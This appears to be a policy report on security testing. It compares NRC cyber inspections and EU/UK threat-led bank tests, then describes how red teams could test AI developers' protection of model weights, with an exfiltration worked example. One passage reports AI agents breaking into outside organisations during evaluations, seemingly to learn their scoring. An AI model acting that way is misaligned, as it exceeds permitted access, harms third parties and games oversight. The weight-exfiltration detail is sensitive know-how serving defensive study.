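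A control can be in place and still not work when it is needed, as with the broken cameras and ignored alarms at Y-12. Suppose that each of the 262 controls in the SL3 standard works 99% of the time, and that they fail independently. On an average day, between two and three would be out of order, and the chance that all 262 were working would be only about 7%. These failures wouldn't necessarily let an attacker in, because the controls overlap and the attacker would have to find the right failure. But an audit in March can't show which controls will fail in June, or whether the ones that fail together protect the same route.

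In the NRC's early exercises, guards often lost at plants whose security plans the NRC had approved, which suggests that meeting a list of security requirements can fall far short of stopping an attack. Those plans concerned guards and fences rather than software, so the failure rate can't be applied to AI developers. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a company with every listed control would defeat its attackers.

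Some of RAND's proposed measures are tests. At ISL4, for instance, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend independent assessments and red-team exercises for each compartment of secret research. These would produce better evidence than a list of safeguards, provided that someone reviewed the results. If the control required only that an exercise take place, a developer could fail the exercise and still comply.

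## Cyber attack tests that regulators already require

Large banks in Britain and the European Union undergo secret test attacks on their working computer systems, while their regulators follow each step. The NRC has staged mock armed attacks on nuclear plants since 1991, but it does not stage attacks on their computers. It requires plants to be able to withstand a cyber attack, and judges whether they can by reviewing their plans and lists of controls and sending inspectors to the site for a week.

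### The nuclear cyber rule

The NRC issued 10 CFR 73.54 two years after it added cyber attack to the DBT. The current text, in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires a licensee to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks up to and including the DBT. The rule covers the systems that a plant uses for safety, security and emergencies, and any supporting equipment. It applies to attacks that expose data, corrupt data or stop equipment from working. The public can't tell how skilled the attackers are supposed to be, because the published part of the DBT lists cyber attack without describing it.

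In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to narrow the rule to digital equipment closely linked to core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, so plants still have to protect a lot of equipment that couldn't cause a meltdown by itself.

Each licensee writes a cybersecurity plan, which the NRC approves. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that 54 of the 55 operating plants had based their plans on a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute. The other plant used the NRC's own guide. Each document lists 147 controls covering technology, daily operations and management. Plants also keep their critical systems off the internet and separate the most sensitive ones from other networks with devices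 that let data flow in only one direction.

Inspectors then check whether the plant has carried out its plan. They visited every two years from 2022 and switched to every three years in 2026. Under NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), two inspectors and an outside specialist spend a week at the plant and examine three critical systems. They look at the equipment, interview staff, and review records and settings.

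The plant has plenty of warning. Inspectors are supposed to ask for general documents about four months ahead, and to ask about the specific equipment they have chosen eight weeks ahead. The licensee therefore has nearly two months to put that equipment in order. (In practice the inspectors often run late. The auditors found that they had sent 64% of their first requests less than four months before the visit.)

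Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors found 339 deficiencies, or about three per inspection, across 73 of the controls in the industry's template. Some of these deficiencies may reflect confusion more than weak security. Licensees told the auditors that the guidance is unclear and that inspectors apply their own interpretations of it. The auditors watched one inspection, during which the inspectors and the licensee disagreed about how to evaluate particular controls. The NRC has only 24 qualified cyber inspectors, who also inspect other areas, such as fire protection. Eight of them have less than a year's experience.

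Two competent people can disagree about whether a control is good enough, and 147 controls leave room for many such disagreements. A checklist may therefore be no more objective than a mock battle. A live attack would at least show whether a control had stopped one particular team.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General still called the inspection programme "fundamentally robust", meaning that it had qualified inspectors, efficient and effective procedures and enough resources. The audit assessed how the NRC inspects, so it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could get into a plant's systems.

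### Why the NRC doesn't attack plants' computers

The NRC doesn't appear to have published a reason for leaving live attacks out of its cyber inspections. The closest thing to an explanation is in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which described the inspections of the time as "largely programmatic and compliance based". It cited NIST's guidance on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The usual tools for testing an office network can be too intrusive for these systems, so NIST recommends testing in a laboratory or on a replica, or monitoring the real system without interfering with it. Licensees similarly told the auditors that they worry more about disrupting operations than about security, because their control systems run continuous processes.

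This is a serious objection. The attackers in an armed exercise only pretend to destroy a pump. Cyber testers can also stop before the last step, but their earlier steps are real, and a scan that wouldn't affect an office computer might make an old controller stop responding. However, the objection applies mainly to the control systems, so testers could still attack a plant's business network, or try to reach the boundary around the control systems and stop there.

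The NRC offers licensees an optional test of the kind NIST recommends. The licensee sets up a virtual copy of its network and attacks it while the NRC watches. If the inspectors decide that the copy reasonably matches the real network and that the attack was a realistic challenge, they can treat parts of the inspection as complete, and the time budgeted for the inspection falls from about 70 hours to about 45. Several plants may share one testing facility if they can show that it represents each of their networks.

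The inspectors' report leaves out any weaknesses that the licensee finds in this test, because licensees are supposed to look for and fix such weaknesses anyway. This gives licensees less reason to run an easy test, but it also means that the public won't learn what weaknesses the tests reveal.

A copy of a plant's network contains only what the plant's engineers know about. If a contractor once connected a modem and forgot to remove it, the modem will probably be missing from the network diagram and therefore from the copy, so testers can't find it even though real attackers might. A copy also has no tired employees who might open a malicious email. Testing on a copy is therefore better for checking a network's design than for finding out how the plant would cope with an attack.

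### How live attacks became a rule in finance

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). Under CBEST, specialist companies attack important banks, insurers and financial infrastructure firms as real attackers might. The European Central Bank later published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could adopt.

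In 2022, the EU passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which made such tests compulsory for the EU's most important financial firms. DORA calls these tests threat-led penetration tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and closely follows TIBER-EU. It presents TIBER-EU as its model and doesn't mention nuclear security, so the resemblance to a force-on-force exercise may well be a coincidence.

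An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. A threat-led test simulates a whole attack on the company, including its staff and procedures. By default, the EU regulation applies to:

- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important
- payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and electronic money companies of a similar size
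- central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds
- central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers so that one firm's default doesn't bring down others
- the largest trading venues and insurers

The authority in charge can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test, or add a firm that isn't on the list. Article 26 of DORA requires each firm to have a test at least once every three years, although the authority can ask for more or fewer (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*). Congress chose the same three-year interval for nuclear plants.

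### One test from start to finish

Suppose the authority notifies a large European bank that it is due for a test. The bank appoints a small "control team" of senior employees to manage the test. Apart from the control team and the board, almost nobody at the bank should know about it, and those who do are meant to refer to it by a code name. The "blue team", the people who will have to defend the bank, aren't told.

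The control team first decides what the testers should attack. The regulation limits the choice to critical or important functions, and the bank must consider how much the rest of the financial system depends on each one. This bank chooses the system that sends payments to other banks. It has six months from the notification to submit its choice, which its board and the authority must both approve. The attack plan will also set "flags", which are specific objectives for the testers, such as gaining the ability to approve a payment. A flag is roughly equivalent to a target set in a nuclear exercise.

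An outside company then prepares a threat intelligence report on which groups might want to attack the bank, how they work, and what they could find out about it. The European Commission expects the report to take about four weeks, while TIBER-EU's *Testing phase* allows about five. The company proposes several scenarios, perhaps a criminal gang that deceives employees, a foreign state that gets in through a software supplier, and a dishonest member of staff. The head of the control team selects at least three. At most one may depart from the current intelligence, for example to test a threat the bank might face in future. The authority has to approve the report before the attack can begin.

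The testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. They gather information about the bank and try to get in, move between systems and reach the flags. They report to the control team and the authority's test managers at least once a week.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them what the regulation calls a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network. By then the bank has shown that it can keep these testers out, at least for a while, and it can use the remaining weeks to find out what would happen if someone got in. In a nuclear exercise, by contrast, attackers who are defeated at the fence never test the inner doors.

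Attacking live systems can crash them, interrupt service, and cause data to be lost or disclosed, so the regulation requires the bank to assess the risks beforehand. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption. If the blue team spots the attack, the control team must stop the alarm from spreading too far and propose a way to continue the test in secret. Afterwards, the testers must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

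After the attack, the control team tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own, and within ten weeks of the end of the attack the two sides replay it together, comparing what the testers did with what the blue team saw. They also work through weaknesses found in the test and anything the testers didn't have time to try. This is called purple teaming because it combines the red team with the blue.

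After the authority accepts both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible for the repair and the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired. If the bank uses all its allowed time and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks, these steps take about 14 months, plus however long the authority takes to approve the documents. An NRC inspection with two visits and a mock attack takes about a month.

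### Who the testers are and who sees the results

An external team of testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of work and at least two other members with two years each. Between them they must have taken part in at least five earlier tests, and they need five references and insurance against their own misconduct or negligence. The threat intelligence staff must meet similar, slightly lower requirements. In exceptional circumstances a bank can hire people who don't meet these requirements, if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk.

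The bank chooses and pays these companies, which could give them a reason to test it less rigorously. The regulation deals with part of this problem. The authority can reject providers who don't meet the requirements, and its staff follow every phase of the test. The people who prepare the threat intelligence must not help defend the bank at the same time, and the testers must not work for an intelligence company that is helping to defend it. These rules would have prevented some arrangements like Wackenhut's, in which one company supplied both the guards and the attackers.

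DORA requires banks classed as "significant" under eurozone supervisory rules, including most of the eurozone's largest, to use external testers for every test. Other firms can use their own employees if the authority approves, but they must use external testers for every third test. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group for at least a year. They know the firm's systems well, which saves time, but they may miss the same weaknesses as the colleagues who built those systems. Britain's regulators "strongly encourage" firms to change testing companies between CBEST assessments, and will question firms that don't.

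The full reports go to the control team, the blue team, the testers and the authority's test managers. The authority also receives the summary and the remediation plan, and the bank's supervisor gets the plan if it is a separate body from the authority. Test managers can ask the bank to leave sensitive details out of the reports. The regulation encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn. The testers may not disclose the results without permission, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them.

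### What the tests have found

Britain's regulators do publish a yearly summary that names no firms. Before 2023 they shared the results only with the firms taking part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The latest summary, Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments. The testers most often played state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and their commonest scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived employees or an insider. They exploited weaknesses in five areas:

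- **Systems and data:** firms had unpatched or badly configured computers and weak encryption of stored data.
- **Passwords and permissions:** firms allowed weak passwords, stored some in readable form, and gave accounts more access than they needed.
- **Detection:** firms had poorly adjusted alarms and missed signs that someone was inside or was copying data out.
- **Network design:** firms failed to separate critical systems from the rest, or the systems where they develop software from the ones that run the business.
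- **Staff:** employees fell for deceptive messages and kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks didn't check who was calling.

Most of these are familiar problems, and the Bank calls some of them "foundational", but testers could still exploit them at some of the most closely supervised companies in Britain. Criminals exploit the same weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the summary, cites Scattered Spider, a group that has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords.

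The findings also show how a control that exists on paper can provide little protection. One weakness was that firms enforced their password standards poorly. An auditor could have confirmed that a standard existed without discovering the passwords that a tester would have found in the spreadsheet.

Firms' self-assessments were more positive. On average, firms rated themselves above their own targets in every area of threat intelligence, which includes collecting information about attackers and acting on it. The two results don't contradict each other, because a firm can know a great deal about its attackers and still be bad at stopping them, but the difference is a reason to be careful with self-assessments.

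The summary is less useful for estimating how often the defence succeeds. The Bank of England counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment, but a tactic is only one step in an attack, such as obtaining a password. The Bank doesn't say how many teams reached their final objectives or how many firms had a given weakness. The NRC has done roughly the opposite, publishing how many exercises the guards lost but not what went wrong.

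The Bank also warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place, so similar weaknesses return. It wants firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk. For example, if a tester found a password in a shared folder, the firm could delete the file in a minute, but it would also need to find out why employees were keeping passwords there.

### A different attacker for each bank

The NRC gives every power reactor the same DBT, but financial regulators vary the simulated attacker by firm. Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) says that the British regulators tailor the simulated attacks to each firm, and the EU regulation gets the same result by requiring a new threat intelligence report for every test. The simulated attackers can therefore change as real criminals and spies change their methods, without a vote by commissioners or a new rule. For example, a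 clearing house that worries about a hostile state can be tested against that threat instead of spending 12 weeks defending against card thieves.

The drawback is that the results are hard to compare. Suppose testers playing a criminal gang reach their flag at one bank in three weeks without help, while testers playing a foreign state reach theirs at another bank in eleven weeks with two leg-ups. The second bank isn't necessarily more secure, since its testers may have been less skilled or had a harder target. A supervisor could draw firmer conclusions if both banks had faced the same attacker under the same rules, as nuclear plants are supposed to.

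Tailoring also gives the bank some influence over how hard its test will be, because its control team selects the scenarios, subject to the authority's approval. GAO had a similar concern about the nuclear industry's comments on the DBT, although the DBT applies to every plant and a bank influences only its own test.

The EU regulation sets no pass mark, and the British summary reports no passes or failures. After an EU test, the authority gives the bank an attestation, which authorities in other member states can rely on. The attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, so a bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag. The bank must still submit a plan to fix the weaknesses they found, and its supervisor can follow up on the fixes.

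Pass/fail grading would suit this kind of test poorly. If the testers reached the flag only because the control team had given them a login, it would be hard to say whether the bank had passed. Grading would also give banks more reason to prepare specially for the test, as nuclear plants did when they hired extra guards before an exercise. A bank's board approves the scope months before the attack, so it could quietly secure the systems the testers were about to target. It has less reason to do so when the worst result is a list of repairs.

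## What a force-on-force test of an AI developer would involve

European regulators have written detailed rules for test attacks on banks, but nobody appears to have written any for AI developers. In their July 2026 paper, Gekker and colleagues list what such rules would have to specify: the attacking team's size, skill, time, budget, permitted tactics and starting access, and how soon the developer must fix whatever the team finds. The only figures they give are example deadlines of two weeks for urgent fixes and four weeks for high-priority ones.

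### Why the rules need numbers

In the AI industry, "red-teaming" usually means prompting a model to see whether it will misbehave. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises this work for concentrating on the model and ignoring easier ways to cause the same harm, and recommends describing the attacker as specifically as possible. A team that wants to steal the weights might never prompt the model, and might instead look for a reused password or a forgotten copy of the weights.

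Gekker and colleagues fear that vague rules would let a developer run a weak test and still truthfully say that it had survived a red team. For example, it could hire three people for two weeks and forbid them to deceive employees. They therefore want the rules to state how many person-years of expert work and how much money a test needs. The rules should also allow tactics that companies tend to forbid, such as running malicious code, deceiving staff, testing the locks, and recruiting an insider or pretending to. The developer's own security team would not know about some of the tests. Gekker and colleagues also warn that organisations may reject rules that are too rigid, which is a bigger worry for a voluntary standard than for a compulsory one.

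A dispute over Anthropic's security policy shows the problem with defining an attacker loosely. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a version of the policy that promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It isn't clear whether that exclusion covers a technician at a cloud company who has physical access to the machines but no permission to open the weights. Under the policy, which the company has since rewritten, Anthropic judged for itself whether it met the standard, and outsiders could dispute the wording but had no test result to examine.

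Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security projects by dividing each project's importance by the effort it would take, then dividing again according to how many groups were already working on it. The project of writing rules for elite red teams came second but wasn't among their ten most important, so it must owe its high rank to needing little effort, being neglected, or both. Only 14 experts scored importance, and seven others estimated effort.

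### Who could play the attacker

A developer can already hire a commercial team to imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. This is plausible because an OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion, more than anyone would spend on a test.

They argue that a government could run better tests than a private company because it can draw on intelligence about real attackers. An agency that knows how a foreign service is breaking into networks this year can try the same methods, while a private tester has to rely on public information. They add that continuous testing might be more useful than an occasional exercise, and point to the NRC's resident inspectors, at least two of whom work full-time at each reactor site.

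*AI Integrity* (2026), which covers secret tampering with models rather than theft, also recommends that the US government organise red-team exercises at leading developers. It cites an earlier government exercise in which fairly unsophisticated attacks exposed weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure. Under its proposal, intelligence agency teams would lead attempts to get into training data, computing clusters and development systems. A test would need both traditional red teams and machine-learning specialists because, according to the paper, red teams are good at breaking into networks but usually know little about attacking machine learning, while the specialists may lack the skills of a state's hackers.

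The case for more red-teaming comes partly from people who sell it. Gekker and colleagues disclose that the red-team specifications are among the recommendations "directly aligned with Irregular's commercial service offerings". Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper. As a reasonable precaution, RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method favoured anyone with a stake in the outcome.

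The conflict of interest affects some claims more than others. A testing company can be expected to say that developers need more tests. It has less to gain from saying that companies like itself can't imitate the most capable states, so that claim deserves more trust. To limit such conflicts in the tests themselves, the paper recommends separating auditors from advisers and rotating assessors.

### Detection, delay and response on a network

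At a nuclear plant, an alarm is useful only if the barriers beyond it delay attackers for longer than the guards take to arrive. The same reasoning applies to a network, although its alarms, barriers and guards take different forms.

Software detects attacks by watching for unusual behaviour. At SL3, RAND recommends automatic alarms for sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. The response begins when a staff member checks the alarm, decides it is real and cuts the connection. Nuclear guards have to interrupt attackers and then defeat them, whereas cutting the connection does both, at least for that attempt. However, the thief keeps any data already taken and can come back for the rest.

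Delay is the hard part, because someone with the right password can get into a computer system in a second. The developer has to add delays on purpose. For example, RAND suggests at SL4 that any change to the code that controls access to the weights should wait at least 24 hours for approval. An attacker who had taken over several employees' computers then couldn't propose and approve a change overnight.

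A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, also creates delay. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. If the network can send out only 100 million bits (100 megabits) per second, copying them takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever method they used.

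The 44-hour estimate is too optimistic, though. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a thief could keep only four of those bits and still have a good model. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, and a fraction of those sections might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look. A thief who needed only 200 gigabytes would finish in 4.4 hours.

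| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 44 hours |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's suggestion for SL4, which is to cap all data leaving the protected area at about 5% of the weights' size per year, slower than a good 1990s dial-up modem.

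A developer that sells access to its model can't easily set its cap that low, because its customers' answers have to leave by the same route. If those answers normally use 60 of the 100 megabits per second, a thief trying to avoid notice has only the other 40 and needs about 111 hours to take the full two terabytes. A thief who uses more starts to slow the service for customers, whose complaints can alert the developer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text generally shrinks much further than weights do, and then lowering the cap. It also sketches a system in which the most capable model answers only short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a cap works only while the weights are much larger than the legitimate output.

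A cap on each account's output can also easily allow more in total than it seems to. For SL3, RAND suggests that researchers who run their own code on the weights might each receive one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months to take the most useful tenth. Together, the accounts could take out 60% of the model in a year, although RAND suggests a total of less than 1% in the same passage.

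A cap on outbound data does not stop someone from carrying a model out on a disk. Developers also need an exception to the cap so they can move their own models to a new data centre, and attackers will try to use it. A good test would include both routes.

Anthropic is one developer that reports having a cap. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's longer report on the same safeguards lists these controls alongside a rule that two people must authorise access, and presents the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. According to a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, the company expected the limits to become low enough to make theft before detection "very difficult", even for an attacker who had got deep into its systems. Anthropic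 doesn't appear to have published the rate, so outsiders can't work out whether copying the weights out under the cap would take hours or years.

### A worked example

The hypothetical test below involves a developer that claims SL3 for a model with two terabytes of weights and a 100-megabit cap. The attacker matches RAND's description of OC3.

The attacking team has ten people, four months and $1 million. If each person costs $20,000 a month, salaries come to $800,000, leaving $200,000 for equipment and software. RAND describes the ten only as experienced professionals in information security, so the rules of the test have to set each person's specialty. In this test, six break into networks and write the software to do it, two know how AI companies run their models, one specialises in deceiving staff and one in getting into buildings. The budget is large for a security test but small compared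 with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model, according to Gekker and colleagues.

On the first day, the team receives the developer's code, a description of its defences, and the laptop and login of a research engineer, who can use the model but can't copy its weights. RAND's list of measures for SL3 supports giving the team this much access, though the developer might object that RAND's lone insider has far less money and skill than the team. The list includes a red team with employee credentials and access to the code, on the assumption that attackers at this level will have some advantage the defenders didn't expect.

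To avoid having the attacking team copy the real weights, a referee from outside the company places a marker file beside them. The file is the same size as the weights but contains random numbers, and a hidden serial number proves where it came from. It has the same protection as the weights because the test is useful only if the marker is as hard to steal. This makes it different from a fake copy that a security team may leave out as bait, which is weakly protected so that thieves will find it. Apart from the referee, only a handful of senior employees know about the marker, because the night shift might guard it specially or ignore alarms about it if they knew.

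The team wins if it moves 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the marker file, to a sealed computer that the referee owns. This threshold is in line with RAND's advice. The developer's two layers of defence are also scored separately. The first is the software that lets employees use the weights without copying them, and the second is the cap together with the alarms and the people who respond to them. RAND wants each layer to hold even if the other has failed completely, and counts the failure of either as a failure of the system.

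In the eleventh week the team finds a way round the first layer. It starts copying at ten o'clock on a Friday night.

| Time | Event | Data copied so far |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The team starts copying | 0 |
| 23:10 | Software raises an alarm | 52 gigabytes |
| 01:00 | An analyst opens the alarm | 135 gigabytes |
| 01:40 | The analyst concludes that it is a theft and calls a manager | 165 gigabytes |
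| 02:27 | The team reaches its target | 200 gigabytes |
| 03:10 | The manager has the connection cut | 232 gigabytes |

Detection took 70 minutes and the response took four hours, so the defenders were 43 minutes too late. Both layers failed, and the referee records the defence as ineffective. If the manager had acted at two o'clock, the second layer would have worked and the result would have been closer to the NRC's "marginal".

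The times are more useful to the developer than the verdict. An alarm that went off instantly would have stopped the theft with 27 minutes to spare. Letting the analyst cut the connection without calling a manager would have left 47 minutes, and halving the cap would have left almost four hours. But a lower cap may slow the service for customers, and an analyst who can disconnect the model without approval will sometimes do so because of a false alarm. A nuclear guard who answers a false alarm loses a few minutes, but disconnecting the model could take a popular product offline, which is probably why the analyst had to call a manager first.

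The developer has two weeks to repair the first layer and four to change its night-time procedures. The team then returns at a time the defenders don't know. It repeats the original attack and also tries variations on it, because a repair can block one trick without fixing the underlying weakness. The alarm again takes 70 minutes, but the analyst responds in 20 and cuts the connection ten minutes later, after 75 gigabytes have left, so the second layer passes. Gekker and colleagues also want rules for weaknesses that a team notices but can't exploit in the time available, and for deciding when the developer needs to redesign a system instead of patching it.

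### What granted access leaves out

Giving the attacking team a login is often the only affordable way to test the inner defences. If the outer layer stops nine attacks in ten, a team that always starts outside will reach the inner layer in only one test out of ten, so the developer could pay for several tests and learn nothing about the inner layer. Teams that test banks' security get the same kind of help when they are stuck.

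Organizers can also give the attacking team access that a real attacker would have to spend money to get. For a test at OC5, Gekker and colleagues would give the team insiders' logins, entry to buildings, full knowledge of the system, and the network access an attacker could gain through a software flaw nobody else had discovered. A state might spend a year finding such a flaw, but the referee can simulate one in an afternoon by opening an account for the team on the affected machine.

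At SL4, RAND also recommends a test in which a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for a way out. It recommends leaving a program on that server that continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet, as an inexpensive check between exercises that the isolation still works.

When the referee grants the attackers access, the test doesn't show how hard that access would have been to get. Real attackers might have failed to find the flaw, or set off an alarm while using it. The referee's choice of where to put the imaginary flaw can determine the result. An account on a machine next to the weights makes the test much harder for the defenders than one on a machine in the marketing department. A real flaw might also be in the alarm software itself, in which case alarms that worked during the test would fail in the attack.

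A test with a planted insider leaves out even more. It shows what a dishonest engineer could do with a login, but not whether an engineer would take a bribe or whether colleagues would notice. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Using a borrowed login doesn't reproduce warning signs such as debts or a sudden interest in other teams' projects, so the test removes one of the better chances of catching an insider. Testers can't really blackmail somebody, but they could ask a volunteer to behave suspiciously and count how many colleagues report it, though people probably treat a slightly odd colleague differently from one they have reason to fear.

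### Disruption, secrets and spillover

A test on live systems can break them. If the attackers crash a computing cluster, they might interrupt months of training or cut off customers, so the referee needs the power to stop the test at once. It also makes sense to let the attackers enter some systems but not change anything in them, and to have them try risky steps on a copy first.

Real attackers may also strike during the exercise. A nuclear plant keeps a second set of guards on duty for that reason, but a developer has one network and usually one night shift. If an analyst dismisses a strange connection as "probably the red team", a real thief could get in. The referee therefore has to be able to say within minutes whether the red team caused an alarm, which is easier if the red team logs every connection it makes.

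The testers also see the developer's code, which may contain research ideas that rivals would pay for, and their final report is in effect a guide to stealing the weights. Gekker and colleagues recommend vetted testers, strict rules on handling data, and several tiers of disclosure, but they don't think a developer should be able to veto part of a test by calling it proprietary. Making the testers work on the developer's own machines would reduce the risk of leaks but slow the test. Government testers would also have to protect their classified techniques, which leave traces in a private company's logs.

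Spillover, in which a test reaches people who never agreed to it, may be the hardest of these hazards to control. A developer can't consent to an attack on behalf of its cloud provider or a contractor. But suppliers are one of the likelier routes to the weights, so leaving them out makes the test much less realistic. Either they would have to agree in advance, or the referee would have to simulate a compromised supplier by giving the attacking team that supplier's access.

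Cybersecurity evaluations of AI models have already led to break-ins at outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined that attack, and that they seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

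These evaluations measured what AI models could do, not how well a developer guarded its weights, but they are still relevant because red teams increasingly have their own AI agents. A human tester would normally recognise a stranger's network and stop, while an agent told to reach a marker file may go through other people's computers to get there. The incidents also happened in evaluations that were supposed to be closed off, and a force-on-force test can't be isolated to the same degree because its purpose is to find real routes out of the developer's network.

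The referee can still limit the damage. Before the test begins, someone should check that the team's tools can't contact any address outside an agreed list, because the Anthropic evaluations show that a planned boundary can be missing from the actual settings. The tools should stop working on a fixed date, and a person should watch any AI agents while they run and be able to shut them all down together. The organisers should also decide beforehand who will warn an outside company if the test reaches it, since its security team would otherwise be responding to what looks like a real attack.

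## What a passed test proves for a network

A developer that passes a mock attack learns that one team, with a few months and a given starting point, couldn't steal its model weights. When a nuclear plant passes, the regulator can assume the result will hold for a while, because the plant will have much the same doors and pumps next year. The regulator can also assume it would know if real attackers later got through. Both assumptions are much weaker for a computer network.

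### A theft that nobody notices

If armed attackers wrecked a reactor, the whole country would hear about it. A decade without such an event is therefore some evidence that the guards are good enough, though perhaps not much, since it may only mean that nobody attacked. An AI developer can't draw the same inference from a decade without a known theft, because a thief who copies the model's weights leaves the original in place, and the theft may go unnoticed.

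Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody stole a developer's weights last year (these figures are invented). If the developer would notice 95% of thefts, a year without an alarm should lower that estimate to about 1%, but if it would notice only 25%, the estimate should fall only to about 16%.

Tests matter more when real failures can stay hidden, but hidden failures also make the tests harder to check. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether organisations that do well in security assessments later have fewer incidents. That study is sensible, but its results could mislead, because a company with poor alarms will report few thefts and may look safer than one that detects them all.

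The best reply is that weights are large, so a developer with a complete record of what left its network could rule out a theft even if no alarm had sounded. Gekker and colleagues suggest formally verifying the software that limits outgoing data and keeps the logs, which means proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires. This has traditionally taken a lot of skilled labour, but they expect AI coding tools to make it cheaper. A mock attack could test the records too. If the team took the marker file without setting off an alarm, the referee could wait a week and then ask the developer to work out from its logs what was taken and when.

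A proof about the network wouldn't rule out someone carrying the model's weights out on a disk. It also wouldn't rule out distillation, in which a rival asks the model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The rival never accesses the weights file, and its traffic may look like a customer's.

### A system that changes every day

A nuclear plant keeps most of its equipment for decades, and the NRC reviews changes to its security plan. An AI developer's engineers change its code throughout the day, new employees arrive, and suppliers update their products. Any of these changes might open a route to the weights that didn't exist during the test.

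Suppose the chance of such a change is 1% each week. Four weeks after a passed test, the chance that no new route has opened is 96%. After a year it is 59%, and after three years, the interval between tests for both nuclear plants and European banks, it is 21%. The 1% is a guess, and the weekly chance might be higher for a developer that rebuilds its data centres for each generation of models.

One response is to test continuously. Gekker and colleagues propose tools that would automatically check who can reach the weights and look for badly configured equipment. With a test every three years, a new route to the weights would stay open for 18 months on average before the next team had a chance to find it, whereas a nightly check might find it by morning. But an automatic check finds only the kinds of mistake it was programmed to find. It could detect a storage folder that anyone on the internet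 can open, but probably not a helpdesk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds upset. The developer would still need people to attack the network at irregular intervals.

Another reply is to put the weights on a small system that rarely changes, and let engineers change everything around it as often as they like. The most ambitious version is the "secure weight module", a proposed device that would hold the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant box. Other computers could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the best existing protections for chips depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them might expose the weights. The module would replace those components with a single device simple enough that engineers might be able to prove parts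 of it secure.

This would keep a test result valid for much longer, since a new payroll system in the office couldn't affect the box. But nobody has built one. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for making hardware that resists tampering by states, and think the complete module is probably several years from production. The module would also run only finished models. Training constantly changes the weights, so a developer would need some other protection for a model still in training.

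### Flaws that nobody can list

Engineers can finish listing a plant's target sets, though they sometimes miss one. Nobody can draw up the corresponding list for a network, because it would have to include undiscovered software flaws.

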